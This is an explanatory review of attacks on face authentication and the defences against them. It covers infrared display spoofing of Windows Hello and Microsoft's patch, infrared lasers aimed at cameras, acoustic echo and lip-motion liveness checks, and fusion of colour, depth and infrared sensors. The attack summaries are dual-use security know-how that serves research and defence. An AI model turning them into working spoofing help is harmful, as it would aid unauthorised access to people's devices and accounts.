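To generate these videos, the model first had to train on nine matched pairs of infrared and colour pictures of each victim. With a single pair, the success rate dropped to 61.25%, probably over fewer than 440 attempts, since 61.25% of 440 is not a whole number. Without any pictures of the victim in the training data, the results were poor. Hu and colleagues blame the small public collection they trained on and expect that enough data would make the pairs unnecessary. As published, the attack does not work from someone's social media videos alone.

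Hu and colleagues expect systems that project a dot pattern, such as Face ID, to stop Red Bleed because the display is flat, but they did not test any of these systems. They also warn that iris and palm readers using near-infrared light rely on the same assumption about displays.

Windows Hello already had a stronger option, enhanced anti-spoofing, which checks both the infrared and the colour picture. The attack failed with that option on, because the modified panel gives the colour camera no usable face. An attacker would have to fake both pictures at once, which is harder but not impossible in principle. Hu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hua-pi, that presented colour, infrared and depth information together and passed a liveness check. They think it would fail against Windows Hello because Hua-pi uses still infrared photos.

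The researchers list several drawbacks of the two-camera mode. Signing in takes longer, and it becomes unreliable in dim light because the colour camera needs a good picture. Users can no longer keep a privacy shutter closed over the colour camera and sign in with the infrared camera alone. The system also becomes stricter after each failed attempt, so a genuine user who fails once in bad light will find the next attempt harder. The paper contains no measurements of these drawbacks.

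### The April 2025 patch

After confirming the attack on 25 September 2024, the team notified Microsoft, HP, Dell and Lenovo. The three laptop makers left the fix to Microsoft, which planned it for June 2025 but released it on 8 April. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-26644. CIRCL's *Windows Hello Spoofing Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists versions of Windows 10, Windows 11 and Windows Server as affected. It rates the flaw "Important" and gives it 5.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, which accounts for the attack's complexity and the need for physical access to the device. Microsoft knew of no real attacks at the time. The advisory classifies the flaw as poor handling of adversarial perturbations, although Red Bleed is a presentation attack.

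Microsoft (2025) states in the notes for update KB5055523 that Windows Hello facial recognition now "requires color cameras to see a visible face when signing in". The same sentence appears in Microsoft's *April 8, 2025—KB5055528 (OS Builds 22621.5189 and 22631.5189)* (2025), which covers the version of Windows 11 that Hu and colleagues had attacked. This second check, previously optional, became part of every face sign-in.

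It is unclear from the wording whether Windows compares the colour face with the enrolled user or only checks that a face is there. Either check would stop a display that works only in infrared, but only the comparison would help against a live person wearing infrared-absorbing ink. Hu and colleagues got their negative result with the older optional mode, and it is unclear from Microsoft's notes whether the new check is the same one.

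The update exposed everyone who used face sign-in to two of the drawbacks the researchers had named. Microsoft warns in its notes that sign-in may fail in low light or with a covered lens, and calls this a design change, but many users took it for a fault. TechRadar reported that sign-in no longer worked unless the privacy shutter was open, and quoted a user who had always kept the camera covered. Windows Latest (2025) found that fingerprints and PINs still worked, and that some people could restore face sign-in by disabling the colour camera in Windows. If their computers then went back to using infrared alone, those users had probably removed the new protection. A thief cannot change that setting on a locked laptop, but would benefit if the owner had already changed it.

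Experience in the dark varied. In the comments under Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft has broken Windows Hello facial recognition*, a reader who signs in with an eye tracker wrote that it still worked without light. Microsoft returned to the problem more than a year later in *Expand passwordless access with confidence*, a blog post of 17 November 2026, which reports that users had called face sign-in in low light "a common point of failure".

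Microsoft's *Low light sign-in for Windows Hello facial recognition* explains that the computer's screen briefly brightens to light the user's face when the infrared camera can detect a face but the colour camera lacks light. The setting is on by default, and anyone who still can't sign in can use a PIN or fingerprint. *Turn On or Off Auto Adjust Screen Brightness during Face Recognition* (Brink, 2026) traces the setting to a test version of Windows 11 from October 2026, so dim rooms remained a known weakness for about 18 months after the patch. The setting doesn't help people who want to keep the shutter closed, because sign-in still uses the colour camera.

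### Infrared light against colour cameras

Infrared light can also interfere with ordinary colour cameras. The human eye responds to wavelengths from about 400 to 700 nanometres, but common camera sensors respond up to about 1,000. Light between 700 and 1,000 nanometres can therefore change the picture while being invisible to people.

Early attacks used infrared lamps, including one that put them in a pair of glasses to keep cameras from detecting a face, but newer face detectors find the faces in that attack's published pictures. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) mounted a small infrared laser in a pair of glasses and aimed it at the camera, which leaves a bright, blurred patch with rings on the image. A weak beam can shift the feature vector enough for the matcher to confuse one person with another, a stronger one hides the wearer's identity, and a very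 strong one stops the software from finding a face. These attacks exploit the false assumption that a colour camera records only what people can see.

In one test, each of 15 attackers could pass as at least one of 1,000 enrolled people. This is a weak form of impersonation because the attacker does not choose the victim, but it would be enough at a door that opens for anyone on a list. Impersonating a specific person was much harder. When the 15 attackers each tried 190 laser settings against five random targets, at most 0.77% of the attempts on any one target succeeded, and no attacker could impersonate more than one target. Wang, Liu and colleagues therefore simulated the laser on stored photos first, to find the most promising settings and pairs of attacker and victim. They report that attacks prepared this way reached success rates such as 80% within about eight seconds. The preparation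 works best for an attacker who knows the matcher and has photos of the enrolled people, and an attacker may not resemble a particular victim closely enough for any setting to work.

Many colour cameras have a filter in front of the sensor that blocks most infrared light. Manufacturers fit it mainly to keep colours natural, but it also weakens infrared laser attacks. The protection depends on the laser's strength and how much light the filter lets through at its wavelength, so a filter chosen for good colours may not be enough against a beam aimed straight into the lens. Many surveillance cameras also move the filter aside at night to see better, which exposes them again.

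An infrared face camera cannot use a filter that blocks infrared, because it needs that light. It usually has a filter that blocks visible light and lets through a band around 850 nanometres. This protects the camera from patterns projected in visible light, but an infrared beam in that band would pass through.

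## Sound

Depth and infrared cameras add parts to a device, but every phone already has a loudspeaker and a microphone. Researchers use them to check faces in two ways. In echo sensing, the phone emits a short, almost inaudible sound and analyses the reflection. The user only has to hold the phone in front of their face. In a lip and voice test, the user reads a phrase aloud from the screen, and software checks that the lip movements in the video match the speech.

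### From chirp to spectrogram

*M³FAS* (Kong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a liveness check that uses a phone's camera, speaker and microphone. The speaker plays nine chirps, short sounds of steadily rising pitch, between 12 and 21 kHz. Background noise is mostly below 8 kHz, so a filter can remove it without harming the chirps. People can hear up to about 15 to 17 kHz on average, which makes part of the signal audible, so the phone plays it quietly.

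For each chirp, the microphone first records the sound that travels straight from the speaker, which is the loudest. It then records the echo from the face, followed by weaker echoes from walls and furniture. If the face is 35 cm away, its echo travels 70 cm at 343 metres per second and arrives after about 2 milliseconds. That delay is long enough to measure with an ordinary microphone, whereas light covers the same distance almost a million times faster.

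The software finds the direct sound by sliding the known chirp along the recording until the two match best. It discards that part and keeps the short stretch that contains the face's echo. It joins the nine echoes and converts them into a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time. A neural network classifies the spectrogram as coming from a live face or a fake.

### How much shape an echo carries

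The range of frequencies in a chirp limits how well it can separate two nearby surfaces. Suppose a chirp rises through a range B (the bandwidth) in a time T, so that its pitch climbs by B/T every second. An echo that arrives τ seconds late differs from the sound then leaving the speaker by a frequency of (B/T)·τ. Two echoes are separable only if these differences are at least 1/T apart, because a recording of length T cannot distinguish closer frequencies. Setting (B/T)·τ = 1/T gives τ = 1/B. In that time sound travels c/B, where c is its speed, and since it has to go out and back, the smallest difference in depth is

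resolution = c / 2B

The earlier system *EchoPrint* (Zhou, Lohokare and colleagues, 2018) used chirps from 16 to 22 kHz. This 6,000 Hz bandwidth gives a resolution of 343/12,000 metres, or about 2.9 cm of depth (5.7 cm of total path). Each M³FAS chirp covers only 5,000 Hz and resolves 3.4 cm. The tip of the nose is about 2 cm in front of the cheeks, so their echoes merge. Separating them would take a bandwidth of about 8,600 Hz, but Zhou and colleagues found that phone sound weakens badly above 20 kHz.

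An echo check therefore cannot map the face in the way a depth camera does. The merged echo still varies with the shape and material of the surface, and a neural network can learn those variations. *Decoding Emotions* (2024), for example, recognises facial expressions using chirps with a resolution of only 4.25 cm.

### M³FAS with both inputs and with one

Kong and colleagues collected about 250,000 pairs of pictures and echoes from 30 people, using three Samsung phones and one Xiaomi. They varied the distance, head angle and background noise. The fakes were faces on paper and on two models of iPad. In each test, they trained the network on some people and tested it on others.

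The network has separate outputs for the picture, the echo and the two together. If the camera or microphone is unavailable, the system uses the output for the remaining input. The table gives the average of APCER (the rate at which fakes are accepted) and BPCER (the rate at which real people are rejected).

| Input | Phone used in training | Phone not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 2.8% | 12.7% |
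| Echo only | 7.1% | 31.5% |
| Both | 2.0% | 10.3% |

The echo improved the result in both tests, but the camera contributed most of the accuracy. On an unfamiliar phone, the echo alone was wrong almost a third of the time, because speakers and microphones differ between models. Much of the combined system's error came from a badly placed threshold. If the threshold had been set for each new phone so that both kinds of error were equal, the error would have been 1.4% for the combined system, but still 21.1% for the echo alone. A phone maker can calibrate each model this way, but it would be much harder for the developer of an app meant to run on every phone.

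Kong and colleagues designed the single-input mode for broken hardware and for users who refuse access to a sensor. An attacker might also exploit it, for example by disabling the microphone to leave only the picture check, but Kong and colleagues did not test this. The combined check is fast enough to be practical, taking 133 milliseconds on a Galaxy S21, 50 more than the picture check alone.

All the fakes were flat, and depth cameras already stop flat fakes well. Kong and colleagues expect echoes to help against masks too, but left this to future work.

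### Recognising a person by echo

EchoPrint combined echoes with the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth in the camera picture, both to identify the user and to stop photos. In a test with 12 new users, it rejected about 10.6% of genuine samples. The reported balanced accuracy of 93.75% implies that it accepted about 1.9% of samples from other people and objects, or roughly one in 50. Current face matchers can work at a false accept rate of one in a million, so an echo is useful only as an addition to the camera.

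Photos of five volunteers, printed in ten sizes or shown on monitors, never passed the echo check, although they easily passed when the system used only visual features. When genuine users wore new glasses or a hat, the system accepted fewer than 10% of their samples until it had retrained on about a minute of new data. In a survey of 20 people, four could hear the signal.

Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Face Recognition In Harsh Conditions*, report average recognition above 95% by sound, with and without a face covering.

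### Masks and unfamiliar people

Silicone reflects sound differently from skin, so an echo might expose a mask with the right shape. In *Sound-Print*, Ramachandra, Singh and Venkatesh (2023) tested this using sound alone on one phone model, with 35 people, two kinds of print, a tablet and four silicone masks. The average error, at the setting where APCER equals BPCER, was 2.33% on the kind of fake used in training and 3.36% on other kinds.

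The timing of the signal makes these figures hard to interpret. As the paper describes it, the phone plays a two-second tone, waits half a second and then starts recording the reflections. An echo from a face 40 cm away arrives in under 3 milliseconds, so the recording should have missed it. The classifier may instead have learned some other difference between the recordings of people and fakes.

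In 2026, Chen and colleagues examined how well echo checks work on people who were not in the training data. They rebuilt *AFace*, a 2024 system whose developers had reported 96.9% accuracy in tests with 40 volunteers. The rebuilt version reached 96.5% when the same people appeared in training and testing. With new people, its accuracy fell to 50.5%, about chance level, and it accepted 44.4% of masks and rejected 54.6% of real faces.

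Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to face shape, which affects an echo much more than the difference between skin and silicone does. The classifier had partly learned particular people's echoes. This matters most at a door or border gate that has to check strangers. A phone can enrol its owner's echo, but the owner would not normally supply recordings of someone in a mask, whereas the participants in this test did.

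The UiAs system places a small radar next to a speaker and microphone. Both sensors measure the same shape from almost the same position, but skin and mask materials affect radio waves and sound differently. The software puts the two sets of measurements on a common scale and subtracts one from the other, which cancels much of the shape and leaves information about the material.

UiAs reached 93.25% accuracy on new people, accepting 4.8% of masks and rejecting 8.7% of real faces. An open-source check that used only the camera accepted 99% of the masks. The test involved 14 people and only one mask modelled on a real person, and it used a laboratory prototype about 20 cm from the face. Rejecting about one real face in 11 would also annoy phone users.

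### Deliberate attacks on the echo

*AFace* reports that earlier acoustic systems cannot resist 3D-printed heads. Those systems relied on each user's head returning a unique echo, but a print can copy the head's shape. *AFace* is meant to resist printed heads by also using the effect of living tissue on the echo's strength. An attacker could look for a more skin-like material. Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this when they covered silicone, latex and resin masks with moist cosmetic sheets. Accuracy stayed at 92.2% or higher, but they did not search for the material most likely to fool the system.

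An attacker could also play a false echo. Zhou and colleagues accept that an attacker could in theory record and replay echoes. They expect this to be difficult, because the echoes are weak and high-pitched and the replay must start at exactly the right moment, but they did not test this. EchoPrint and M³FAS each use a fixed signal, so an attacker with the same app could study it in advance, just as DepthFake exploited a fixed pattern of dots. Chen and colleagues name injected sound and radio signals as a possible attack and leave defences to future work.

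Loud noise in the same frequency band can jam an echo check. Jamming alone only locks the user out, but if the device then falls back on a weaker check, an attacker could try to fool that check instead. None of these studies tested an attacker who jams the signal to force this fallback.

Chen and colleagues did not test UiAs against adversarial patterns. They trained it to accept live people with glasses and face coverings, so it would probably pass a live attacker wearing patterned glasses. A system that compares the echo from a face with the enrolled user's echo, as EchoPrint does, is more likely to detect that the face belongs to someone else.

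### Do the lips match the voice?

Some of the remote face checks that cloud companies sell to banks and government services ask the user to speak. The service displays random digits, the user reads them aloud on video, and the software checks that the speech contains the right digits. It may also check that the lips match the sound. Developers can train a network for this on videos of people talking, until it gives a high score to mouth movements and sounds that belong together. The lips have to close for a "b" or an "m", for example, so an open mouth at that moment lowers the score. Checking that the voice belongs to the user is a separate step, which attackers can target with voice cloning.

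Asking the user to say random digits should stop an attacker from replaying an old video. *Seeing is Living?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested six vendors of remote face checks with normal videos, videos whose speech did not match the lips, and videos with speech but no lip movement. Most of the services that asked for speech did not check that it matched the lip movements. One leading Chinese provider advertised lip reading, yet a video with motionless lips could pass its check.

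An attacker could therefore add a synthetic voice reading the digits to a fake video of the victim. For the few services that did compare lips and speech, the attacker had to film a person saying the requested digits and then transfer the victim's face onto the film. This takes more work, but it means that matching lips and speech on a new phrase do not prove that the real user is speaking. Li and colleagues concluded that the random digits added little security and recommended more varied prompts. They uploaded the fakes directly to the services, so the results apply to injection attacks and do not show how often a video on a screen would pass. The services may also have improved since 2022.

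The generators have improved too. For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 consenting people speaking five languages on their own webcams, and made about 380,000 fake clips with 11 video methods and four voice cloners. Eight of the video methods date from 2025 or 2026. Existing detectors were much less accurate on fakes that kept the real audio. Segna and colleagues suggest that detectors combining sound and picture rely too heavily on the match between lips and voice.

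Face swapping replaces the face but keeps the original person's speech and movements, so the lips and voice still match. If an attacker reads out the prompt while digitally wearing the victim's face, a test that compares lips and voice has little to detect, although the voice would still be the attacker's.

Detectors can also look for forgery without using the sound. *Ariadne's Thread of LipSync* (2026) tests whether lip movements fit head movements. Its detector averaged 94.6% accuracy on ten generators, but it was trained on all ten, and some are older tools such as Wav2Lip. The result therefore gives little idea of how well it would detect fakes from a new generator.

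### Sensing the lips by echo

Echo sensing can also check whether the lips are physically moving. Zhang, Tan and Yang built VoiceGesture, which emits a high-pitched sound while the user speaks a passphrase and detects mouth movements from the reflection. It is meant to tell a live speaker from a recording, since a loudspeaker has no moving lips.

*Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns* (2021) applies the idea to face recognition with a system called FaceLip. The paper also describes an inexpensive attack that projected a manipulated video of a face onto a 3D model of a head and fooled face recognition services, including those of Microsoft and Amazon. The projected lips appear to move, but the surface of the model does not, so an echo should expose the attack.

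According to the FaceLip paper, earlier systems that use sound to read lips cannot distinguish a fresh echo from a replayed or synthetic one. FaceLip varies its signal at random, so an echo recorded earlier does not match the new signal. To forge a matching echo, an attacker would have to detect the new signal, compute how moving lips would reflect it and play back the result almost at once.

A flexible mask's mouth moves when the wearer speaks, so FaceLip's defence against such masks depends on each person's lip movements being distinctive enough to identify them. The evaluation involved 44 people, too few to show how often two people in a large population move their lips alike.

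## Combining several sensors in one decision

Attackers have fooled colour, depth and infrared cameras individually. A device with several of these cameras has to combine their readings into one decision. Depending on how it does this, an attacker may need to fool all the sensors or only one.

### Liveness check or matcher

In many devices, the depth or infrared reading goes only to the liveness check, and the matcher compares just the colour picture. This design protects the matcher only if a live face is also unaltered. A live attacker in adversarial glasses has a real nose and real skin, so the liveness check correctly reports a live person. The matcher then receives the colour picture with the glasses' pattern in it, as it would on a device with a single camera.

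Research on adversarial accessories often leaves out the liveness check. Hu and colleagues criticise published attacks with glasses, hats, stickers, make-up and projected light for this, and doubt that these attacks would pass a liveness check. The trial of 3D-printed face pieces on devices with depth cameras is an exception. On the device tested with 50 attackers, about 70% of those who fooled the matcher also passed the depth check.

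Chong, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions*, trained a liveness check, CTNet, on colour, depth and infrared pictures from WMCA, the collection behind the 2019 four-sensor test. They left one type of fake out of the training data at a time, then tested on that type. The average error (the mean of APCER, the share of fakes accepted, and BPCER, the share of real people rejected) was 0% for prints, screens, paper masks, rigid masks and artificial heads, 2.59% for flexible masks and 13.45% for glasses. If none of the error for glasses came from rejecting real people, CTNet accepted 26.9% of the glasses. Seven other detectors had average errors between 10% and 33.5% on the same test.

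Chong and colleagues explain that the glasses cover only a small area around the eyes, so the real skin on the rest of the face misleads the detectors. Adversarial frames should mislead them in the same way. But the glasses in WMCA carry no pattern computed to mislead a matcher, so the test measures only how easily a worn object gets past the liveness check. An attacker could also target the matcher and the liveness check together. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) covers such attacks.

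Extra sensors should help more against a live attacker if they also feed the matcher, as depth does in Face ID. Patterned frames hardly change the shape of the cheeks, nose and chin, so a matcher that compares depth would still measure the attacker's own face. It could still be fooled, since impersonation with projected light succeeded against 3D matchers in 40% of attempts on real people.

### Fusing pictures, features or scores

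Engineers can combine the sensors' data at three points. Input fusion stacks the pictures before the network processes them. In one version, a small trainable filter computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the colour, depth and infrared values at that point. The network then processes the result like an ordinary picture, so a bad depth reading affects every later step.

Feature fusion gives each sensor its own branch of the network. Each branch turns its picture into a list of numbers, and the network combines the lists. In many recent designs the branches also exchange information while they process their pictures. For example, an odd patch in the colour picture can change how much weight the network gives to the same patch in the depth map.

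In score fusion, a separate detector for each sensor gives a score, and a fixed rule combines the scores. In an invented example, scores run from 0 (fake) to 1 (live) and the threshold is 0.5. A good mask gets 0.8 from the colour detector, 0.9 from the depth detector and 0.2 from the infrared detector. A system that averages the scores gets 0.63 and accepts the mask. A system that uses the lowest score rejects it, because one low score is enough to block entry.

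The lowest-score rule rejects more genuine users than a single detector would. If each of three detectors wrongly rejects 2% of genuine users, and their mistakes are independent, the three together reject 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. Designers usually prefer feature fusion because it is more accurate on test data. However, a network that fuses features learns from its training data how much weight to give each sensor, and it has no explicit rule that lets one sensor block entry.

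### How a network comes to depend on one sensor

Training can leave a network dependent on whichever sensor is easiest to learn from. Take a simple network that adds up one contribution from each branch to get a total *z*, and turns it into a probability that the face is live:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For a live face, the correct answer is 1. In the usual training method, the correction that reaches every branch is proportional to the remaining error, 1 − p. At the start, z is 0, so p is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. If the depth branch learns quickly and soon contributes 4 to z by itself, p rises to 0.982 and the error falls to 0.018. The infrared branch then receives a correction about 28 times weaker than at the start, even if it has learned almost nothing.

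Relying mainly on the depth branch does no harm as long as the fakes are flat. But if an attacker wears a 3D mask, the depth branch misclassifies it, and the other branches are too poorly trained to correct the error. *Suppress and Rebalance* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this modality imbalance.

A network can also depend too much on a combination of sensors. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Representation and Synergy Invariances*, give the example of a detector trained on fakes that are both flat in the depth map and shiny in the colour and infrared pictures. The detector may learn to rely on the two signs appearing together. A mask doesn't show both signs, so the detector can miss it even though the individual pictures still contain useful clues.

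### MMDG and DADM

In a 2024 paper, Lin and colleagues introduced MMDG, a feature-fusion method that tries to limit the harm from an unreliable sensor. It cuts each colour, depth and infrared picture into 196 patches and sends them through a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. MMDG keeps that network's weights fixed and trains only small modules added between its layers.

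MMDG estimates how uncertain the network is about each patch by repeating part of the calculation several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measuring how much the result varies. It then multiplies the patch's influence on the other sensors by e^(−r·u), where *u* is the variation and the constant *r* sets how strongly variation reduces influence. Depth and infrared never influence each other directly, because both change a lot from one camera model to another and could make each other less reliable.

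The second part, ReGrad, deals with imbalance during training by trimming the correction of whichever sensor is learning faster. For example, if the slower sensor's correction is the vector (1, 0) and the faster sensor's is (2, 3), the two do not conflict, so MMDG keeps only (2, 0), the part of the faster correction that points the same way as the slower one. If the faster correction were (−2, 3), its horizontal part would undo what the slower sensor is learning, so MMDG would remove that part and keep (0, 3). MMDG also shrinks what remains if the faster sensor is uncertain.

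*DADM*, a paper by Yang, Lin and colleagues for the 2025 ICCV computer vision conference, replaces the random switching-off with a learned estimate of reliability. For each pair of sensors, a small module combines the two sets of features and produces two masks, each with a number between 0 and 1 for every patch. DADM multiplies the features by these numbers, so patches with low values count for less.

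DADM trains the masks by increasing an estimate of the mutual information between the two sensors, defined as

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. If an infrared patch is equally likely to show skin or paper, the uncertainty is 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 bit if the depth patch removes all of that uncertainty, and 0 if it removes none. The idea is that a reliable sensor should reduce the uncertainty about the others. Agreement between sensors does not guarantee reliability, though, since a good mask can look plausible in both the colour picture and the depth map.

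The other half of DADM deals with differences between datasets. If all the live faces in one dataset are sharp and all the prints are blurry, a network may learn to treat sharpness as a sign that a face is live. DADM therefore looks for a single boundary between live and fake faces that is also the best boundary for each training dataset separately, which rules out shortcuts that work in only one dataset. It also keeps the angles between the sensors' feature vectors similar across datasets.

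In example pictures that Yang, Lin and colleagues analysed, DADM gave depth little weight for a mask and for fake eyeglasses, and more weight for a print. For a live face, it used all three sensors. A few pictures cannot show how consistently it does this, but the pattern fits what each sensor measures.

### Results inside and outside the training data

Combining sensors is very accurate when the training and test pictures come from the same collection. *A Dataset and Benchmark for Large-Scale Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019) introduced CASIA-SURF, which has 1,000 people, when other collections had fewer than 170. CTNet, trained and tested on CASIA-SURF, had an average error of 0.39%. All the fakes in CASIA-SURF are prints, some with parts of the face cut out.

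CTNet's average error rose to 14.96% when it was trained on CASIA-SURF and tested on WMCA, but was 5% when the datasets were swapped. WMCA has more types of fake and a wider range of skin tones, so a detector trained on it works better on other datasets. A bank or phone maker can't assume that its users and attackers will resemble the training data, so these higher error rates are the more relevant ones.

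Lin and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for this problem from four datasets, with fakes that include prints, screens and masks. A detector is trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, and the results are averaged over the four possible choices. Several newer methods have been tested the same way, including RiSe (Lin and colleagues, 2025) and MMDA, described in *Denoising and Alignment* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The table gives average errors with all three sensors and with one or two missing.

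| Method | All sensors | Depth missing | Infrared missing | Both missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMDG (2024) | 19.25% | 24.89% | 23.39% | 25.26% |
| DADM (2025) | 13.63% | 21.56% | 20.82% | 22.61% |
| RiSe (2025) | 7.70% | 13.52% | 11.53% | 15.52% |
| MMDA (2025) | 4.00% | 11.10% | 5.98% | 13.36% |

The error fell by almost four fifths in about a year. Part of the gain probably comes from a better starting network. RiSe and MMDA build on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, while MMDG and DADM start from an older kind trained on labelled photographs. In the comparison by Yang, Lin and colleagues, CLIP had an average error of 23.80% without a special method for fusing sensors. The older kind of network had an error of 35.16% in the MMDG paper.

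RiSe also changes the boundary to a sphere around live faces and treats anything outside it as fake, because live faces resemble one another while fakes differ from them in many ways. MMDA compares pictures from the same collection to find the noise they share, such as the peculiarities of one camera, and subtracts it.

Xun Lin and Zitong Yu co-authored all four papers and the benchmark, so independent tests would be valuable. The comparison in the RiSe paper leaves out MMDA, which has the lower error. An average error of 4% is still high for a bank or a border gate, and it doesn't show how the errors divide between rejecting real users and accepting fakes. A company that wanted to reject no more than 1% of its customers might have to accept much more than 4% of the fakes.

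Adding sensors can make a detector worse. Lin and colleagues (2024) added depth and infrared pictures to the input of SSDG, an older detector for colour pictures. On datasets it had not been trained on, it did worse than with colour alone. Depth and infrared pictures change more with the lighting and the camera model than colour pictures do, so each added sensor adds another way a new device can differ from the training data.

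### When a sensor is missing

The benchmark simulates a broken or absent sensor by replacing its image with zeros. All four methods in the table lost more accuracy without depth than without infrared.

Chong and colleagues found the same with CTNet, which handles a missing sensor differently. During training, it learns to predict the depth and infrared features from the colour picture, and it substitutes these predictions when a sensor is missing. On collections similar to the training data, its average error was 1.17% with all three sensors, 1.33% with colour and depth, 4.71% with colour and infrared, and 5.79% with colour alone. When it was tested on WMCA after training on two other collections, the errors were 16.51%, 17.16%, 18.76% and 22.56%, in the same order. The extra sensors cut the error by about four fifths on familiar data, but only by about a quarter on unfamiliar data.

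Some older methods did better with both extra sensors missing than with only one missing. For example, the detector SSAN had an average error of 36.77% without depth, 41.20% without infrared, and 33.52% without either. Lin and colleagues (2024) conclude that the remaining extra sensor was misleading the network. The zeros that replaced the missing inputs may also have contributed, since a network never trained on blank inputs can respond to them unpredictably.

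Researchers continued both kinds of test in 2026. *MMDG-Bench* (2026) trains detectors on two of three collections and tests them on the third. *FMA-Net* (2026), from November, removes depth or infrared from 70% or 100% of the samples in both training and testing, and fills in the missing pictures before the liveness check. *FMA-Net* and the missing-sensor tests of MMDG and CTNet always keep the colour picture, so they do not cover a dark room, where the colour camera fails. *MMDG-Bench* does test depth and infrared together without colour.

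The missing-sensor results also matter for security because, as with echo checks, an attacker may be able to force the device into its weaker mode by covering or blinding a sensor. Losing both extra sensors raised DADM's average error from 13.63% to 22.61%, and an attacker would choose the fake that works best in that mode. A device can avoid this by refusing to continue without all its readings, but then an owner with a broken sensor must use another method, such as a PIN.

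### Patterns aimed at a fused system

The benchmarks contain recorded fakes that nobody designed to defeat a particular detector, so they provide little evidence of how a fused network would perform against an attacker who studies it and computes a pattern to defeat it.

Such an attacker might need to fool only one sensor. Suppose again that a network adds up the contributions of its sensors, and that a fake gets −4 from depth and −3 from infrared. If the attacker can find a colour pattern that contributes +9, the total is +2 and the network gives an 88% probability that the face is live. Depth and infrared both correctly indicated a fake, but the network did not limit how much the colour picture could contribute. Kilany and Mahfouz report that fused systems can fail when an attacker targets only one input.

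MMDG's uncertainty estimate might weaken the effect of such a pattern if the network's response to it varied a lot. But an attacker with access to the network could search for a pattern that gives a consistent wrong answer. Training on examples with one attacked input, or capping each sensor's contribution, might also help. The experiments with MMDG and DADM cover unfamiliar cameras and fakes, but not this kind of attacker.

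Attackers can also prepare something for each sensor. VIPatch, a 2026 attack summarised by the open-source face analysis project InsightFace, targets detectors that use visible and infrared images. The attacker wears a coloured face mask to mislead the visible-light detector and a sticker resembling a bandage to mislead the infrared one. Software designs the two items together. The tests covered distances of one to three metres and light levels from 200 to 12,000 lux, roughly from a dim office to outdoor daylight. The attack breaks the assumption that an object made for one part of the spectrum will leave the other sensor unaffected. Because VIPatch targets detectors, it does not show that the wearer could pass as someone else.

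### Forging every reading at once

Some attacks forge the readings of several sensors at once. DepthFake forged both a colour picture and its depth, and passed combined depth and colour checks more than half of the time. *Spoofing Real-world Face Authentication Systems through Optical Synthesis* (Yan and Yang, 2023) went further with Hua-pi, which combines a colour picture on a display with a printed infrared photo and forged depth. Each sensor therefore receives its own version of the victim's face. According to Hu and colleagues, Hua-pi got past the liveness check without knowledge of the model's inner workings.

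Hua-pi works because devices normally rely on the assumption that all their sensors measure the same object. An attacker can use optics to send different light to each sensor, even when they point in the same direction. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) exploit the same assumption with SynthIR, an attack on software that checks whether a photo shows a real scene or another picture. A filter that treats visible and infrared light differently lets the attacker control the colour picture and the depth reading separately. The attack got past leading detection methods in tests with portraits. These methods were not face login systems, but such systems also rely on colour and depth coming from one object.

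Movement is harder to forge consistently across sensors. Hua-pi uses a still infrared photo, while Red Bleed produced moving infrared images but no usable colour image. An attacker who combined the two would need synchronised colour and infrared videos. If the system also checked depth, the 3D shape of the face would have to move in time with both videos.

A liveness check can look for such mismatches directly. CTNet compares how the features change from one sensor to the next, because these changes are more alike among live faces than between live faces and fakes. The difference was clearer for pairs of sensors that included depth than for the colour and infrared pair. To fool such a check, an attacker would have to make each picture look real and also reproduce the relationship between the pictures. Chong and colleagues tested CTNet on ordinary fakes, so its resistance to an attack like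 Hua-pi is unknown.

### When one sensor is enough

An attacker has to beat every sensor only if each one can block entry by itself and the device treats a missing reading as a failure. Averaging the sensors' scores or fusing their data in one network does not guarantee this. Even then, the extra sensors add little protection if the same fake works on several of them. Suppose three checks each let through 10% of fakes. Only 0.1% would pass all three if the checks made independent mistakes, but 10% would pass if the same masks fooled every check.

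A live attacker wearing an adversarial accessory already meets most of the conditions that the extra sensors check. If those sensors feed only the liveness check, the attacker mainly has to beat the colour matcher. Connecting the sensors to the matcher is easiest on a phone or laptop, where the owner can enrol with the same sensors. A border gate or bank that compares a face with a passport photo has no stored depth map to use. Infrared is more practical there, because a matcher can compare an infrared picture with an ordinary colour photo, as the matchers in Cohen and Sharif's experiment did. Adversarial glasses fooled those matchers too, but an attacker facing a device that matched both infrared and colour pictures would need a pattern that worked in both kinds of light.

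## Requiring a second biometric trait

The extra sensors discussed so far mostly measure the same face, so one well-made object in front of the camera can affect several of them. A fingerprint, an iris or a voice provides separate evidence. Patterned glasses may make an attacker's face look like the victim's to a face matcher, but they don't change the attacker's fingerprint, which should still get a low score. Whether that low score keeps the attacker out depends on how the system combines it with the high face score.

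### Combining two scores

A system can combine traits, as it can sensor readings, at any stage from the raw data to the final decision. *A Comprehensive Overview of Biometric Fusion* (Singh, Singh and Ross, 2019) reports that most published work combines match scores, because commercial matchers usually output their scores but seldom the features behind them. If a matcher outputs only a yes or a no, the system can still combine the decisions.

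Under the both-must-pass rule, the system accepts the user only if the face score and the fingerprint score each reach their own threshold. Under the either-may-pass rule, one score reaching its threshold is enough. The sum rule adds the two scores and compares the total with a single threshold, so a very good face score can make up for a poor fingerprint score.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the false match rates of the two matchers, and q₁ and q₂ their false non-match rates. If the matchers make their mistakes independently, the rates for the whole system are:

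both must pass: FMR = p₁·p₂, FNMR = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

either may pass: FMR = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), FNMR = q₁·q₂

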